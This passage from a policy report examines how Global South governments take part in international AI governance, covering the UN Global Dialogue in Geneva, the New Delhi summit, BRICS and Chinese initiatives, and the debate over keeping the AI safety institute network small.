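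Bissyandé and his colleagues on the panel can influence how governments describe a problem, but they can't propose solutions. The panel's first report attributes the AI divide to countries' unequal capacity to shape AI development as well as to unequal access, which is close to what many Global South governments have argued. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

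### What governments asked for in Geneva

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This fits Abungu and colleagues' warning that Global South governments may not argue for caution.

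Governments also disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the joint statement by the G77 and China did not mention them, while the statements by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay did. Uruguay belongs to the G77 and had spoken for it at the vote in February, but a joint statement has to suit all the group's members. Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, so the disagreement was not simply between rich and poor countries.

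The meeting adopted no rules. Its output was a summary by the two co-chairs, which other governments did not negotiate. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that this reduces its political weight. The summary identifies four areas of agreement:

- AI can help development if countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment.
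- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Civil society groups asked for the summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and AI that makes lethal decisions, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of these bans is among the four areas of agreement.

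This forum meets again in New York in May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs, but it has no mandate to meet after that.

### Summits and clubs outside the UN

India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first in a Global South country. A host has more influence than a guest because it chooses the subjects. India focused on access and practical uses, whereas the British summit had focused on severe risks. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, which is voluntary. Leading American and Indian developers also promised to improve testing in different languages and settings, but they face no penalty if they fail to do so.

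The host also drew in people who seldom attend such meetings. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that its programme paid for four dozen academics and campaigners from the Global Majority to travel there. This figure measures attendance, not whether any of them changed the declaration.

BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance, better access to technology for developing countries, and fair payment for those whose protected work trains AI models. The statement created no fund and no way to collect the payments. Several of its goals reappeared in the UN talks, but the G77 had long wanted most of them too, so it is hard to credit BRICS.

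China is setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. A year after the proposal, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Few of them are African and none is Western. Experts at a Brookings meeting, whom Tanner and colleagues quote anonymously, saw the organization as more of a show than a source of clear commitments. They thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models. The organization may take several years to offer anything, and its members could then gain from having joined early.

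Some governments are taking part in both UN and US-led efforts. El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica helped negotiate the resolution behind it. Both joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, as did Argentina, Chile and Panama. Joining requires little of them and may help if the United States restricts access to its models or chips.

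African presidents also sit alongside AI hardware suppliers on the AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. A president might use the meetings to ask Nvidia for chips, but the commission's announced aims don't oblige the company to supply any.

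### The paradox of participation

In 2022 the researcher Marie-Therese Png described a "paradox of participation" in AI governance, in which governments and institutions formally include people from the Global South but leave them out of decisions about resources and priorities. Inclusion can make matters worse if organizers cite their attendance as proof that the process was fair.

Okolo and Raji give examples of countries with a marginal role in making AI rules. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay follow the OECD's AI principles but are not OECD members. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international AI treaty, but none of them had signed it by July 2025. Their participation in the negotiations does not mean that they approved of the result.

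One way to test the paradox is to follow particular proposals into final texts and budgets.

| Proposal | Main supporters | What the texts contain | Money or duties that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in many languages | Kenya, India, Costa Rica | Agreement in the Network, voluntary promises by developers | None known |
| Help with computing power and skills | G77 and China | Calls for investment in the Dialogue's summary | A network of training centres, no large fund |
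| Study of AI's environmental effects | Kenya | A UN Environment Assembly resolution | A UN report, with no duties for data centres |

Global South governments have had more influence over what is tested than over who controls the testing. Multilingual testing has gone furthest. The Network has run such tests, and its members then agreed in February 2026 that evaluations should take languages into account. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a minimum set of shared practices by 2027, including common terms, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The four areas of agreement mention "interoperable approaches" but not a deadline or multilingual tests. No one seems to have given Kenya's institute money or computers to run these tests.

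The proposal on computing power was scaled back more. In 2024 a UN advisory body of 39 experts recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network for building skills and a global fund for AI. Six of the experts were African, including Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo. The panel and the dialogue now exist, and a UN-supported network of AI centres opened in July 2026 with a Kenyan university as a founding member.

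The fund has made less progress. At governments' request, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on voluntary ways to finance it. In New Delhi he set a target of $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the first phase of the data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. No pledges close to that amount appear to have followed. The Dialogue's summary still only "notes calls for greater investment in computing power," according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

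Rich countries accepted the meetings and reports but held back on the money, as bargaining theory would predict when the other side has little to withhold. African governments have also struggled to raise money themselves. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration proposing a $60 billion AI fund, but the declaration did not commit any of them to pay.

Kenya's resolution on AI and the environment is the best evidence against a strict version of the paradox. Kenya hosted the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, proposed the text and got it adopted. The resolution requires the UN Environment Programme to report on AI's use of energy, water and minerals and on its electronic waste. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, attributes Kenya's success to appointing a technology envoy with a clear mandate, and argues that other African countries lack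 coordination more than resources. He runs an index of African AI governance, so he has an interest in that view. The resolution does show that a government without frontier models can set an agenda, though Kenya chose a subject on which other countries could agree without giving up much.

Cai and Guan would judge inclusion by whether a government can afterwards evaluate a model, regulate what it buys, build datasets and get computing power. They presented their report in Shanghai at the conference where China promoted its new organization, which promises to help countries do these things. Their standard is still useful, and it applies equally to China.

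### The case for a small network

Defenders of a small network have good reasons to limit its membership. Few government employees understand advanced AI well enough to test it, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* warns that the growing number of international AI initiatives takes up these employees' time. A small network can also work faster than the UN, since ten institutes can agree on a scoring method in months. The UN needed half a year of consultations to prepare a two-day discussion.

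Some tests also require secrecy. Evaluators may have to work with methods for getting a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and Canada's institute argues that they should withhold such details even when they publish the rest of their methods. Developers will share an unreleased model more readily with two or three governments than with 193. If a wider membership led companies to withdraw access, everyone, including people in Kenya, would know less about the risks.

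These arguments justify limits on access to the most sensitive tests. They are less convincing for a Kiswahili fraud test on a model that anyone can download. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier for an eight-processor server, Kenya's institute could run the best open-weight model for a week for about $3,400. Staff would cost more, and tests of AI agents can take much longer, but the cost of renting chips is probably not the main obstacle to testing released models.

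*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* proposes changes that would keep the Network small. Each member would lead work on at least one type of harm and get direct access to the models. The lead institutes would check automatic scoring separately in every language. Members could publish their own findings and reuse the tasks and tools they helped build. Singapore and the UK would lose some control over consistency, but they would find more of the scoring errors that a Kiswahili or Telugu speaker notices at once.

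Kenya has little leverage to demand these changes. If it stopped contributing, the other members could hire Kiswahili speakers elsewhere, just as they tested Hindi without India. Its strongest argument is that its help improves the Network's results, which may persuade a lead institute that cares about accuracy. India could ask for more because developers want Indian customers. It could make its own institute's tests a condition of government contracts, even if the Network never invites it to join.
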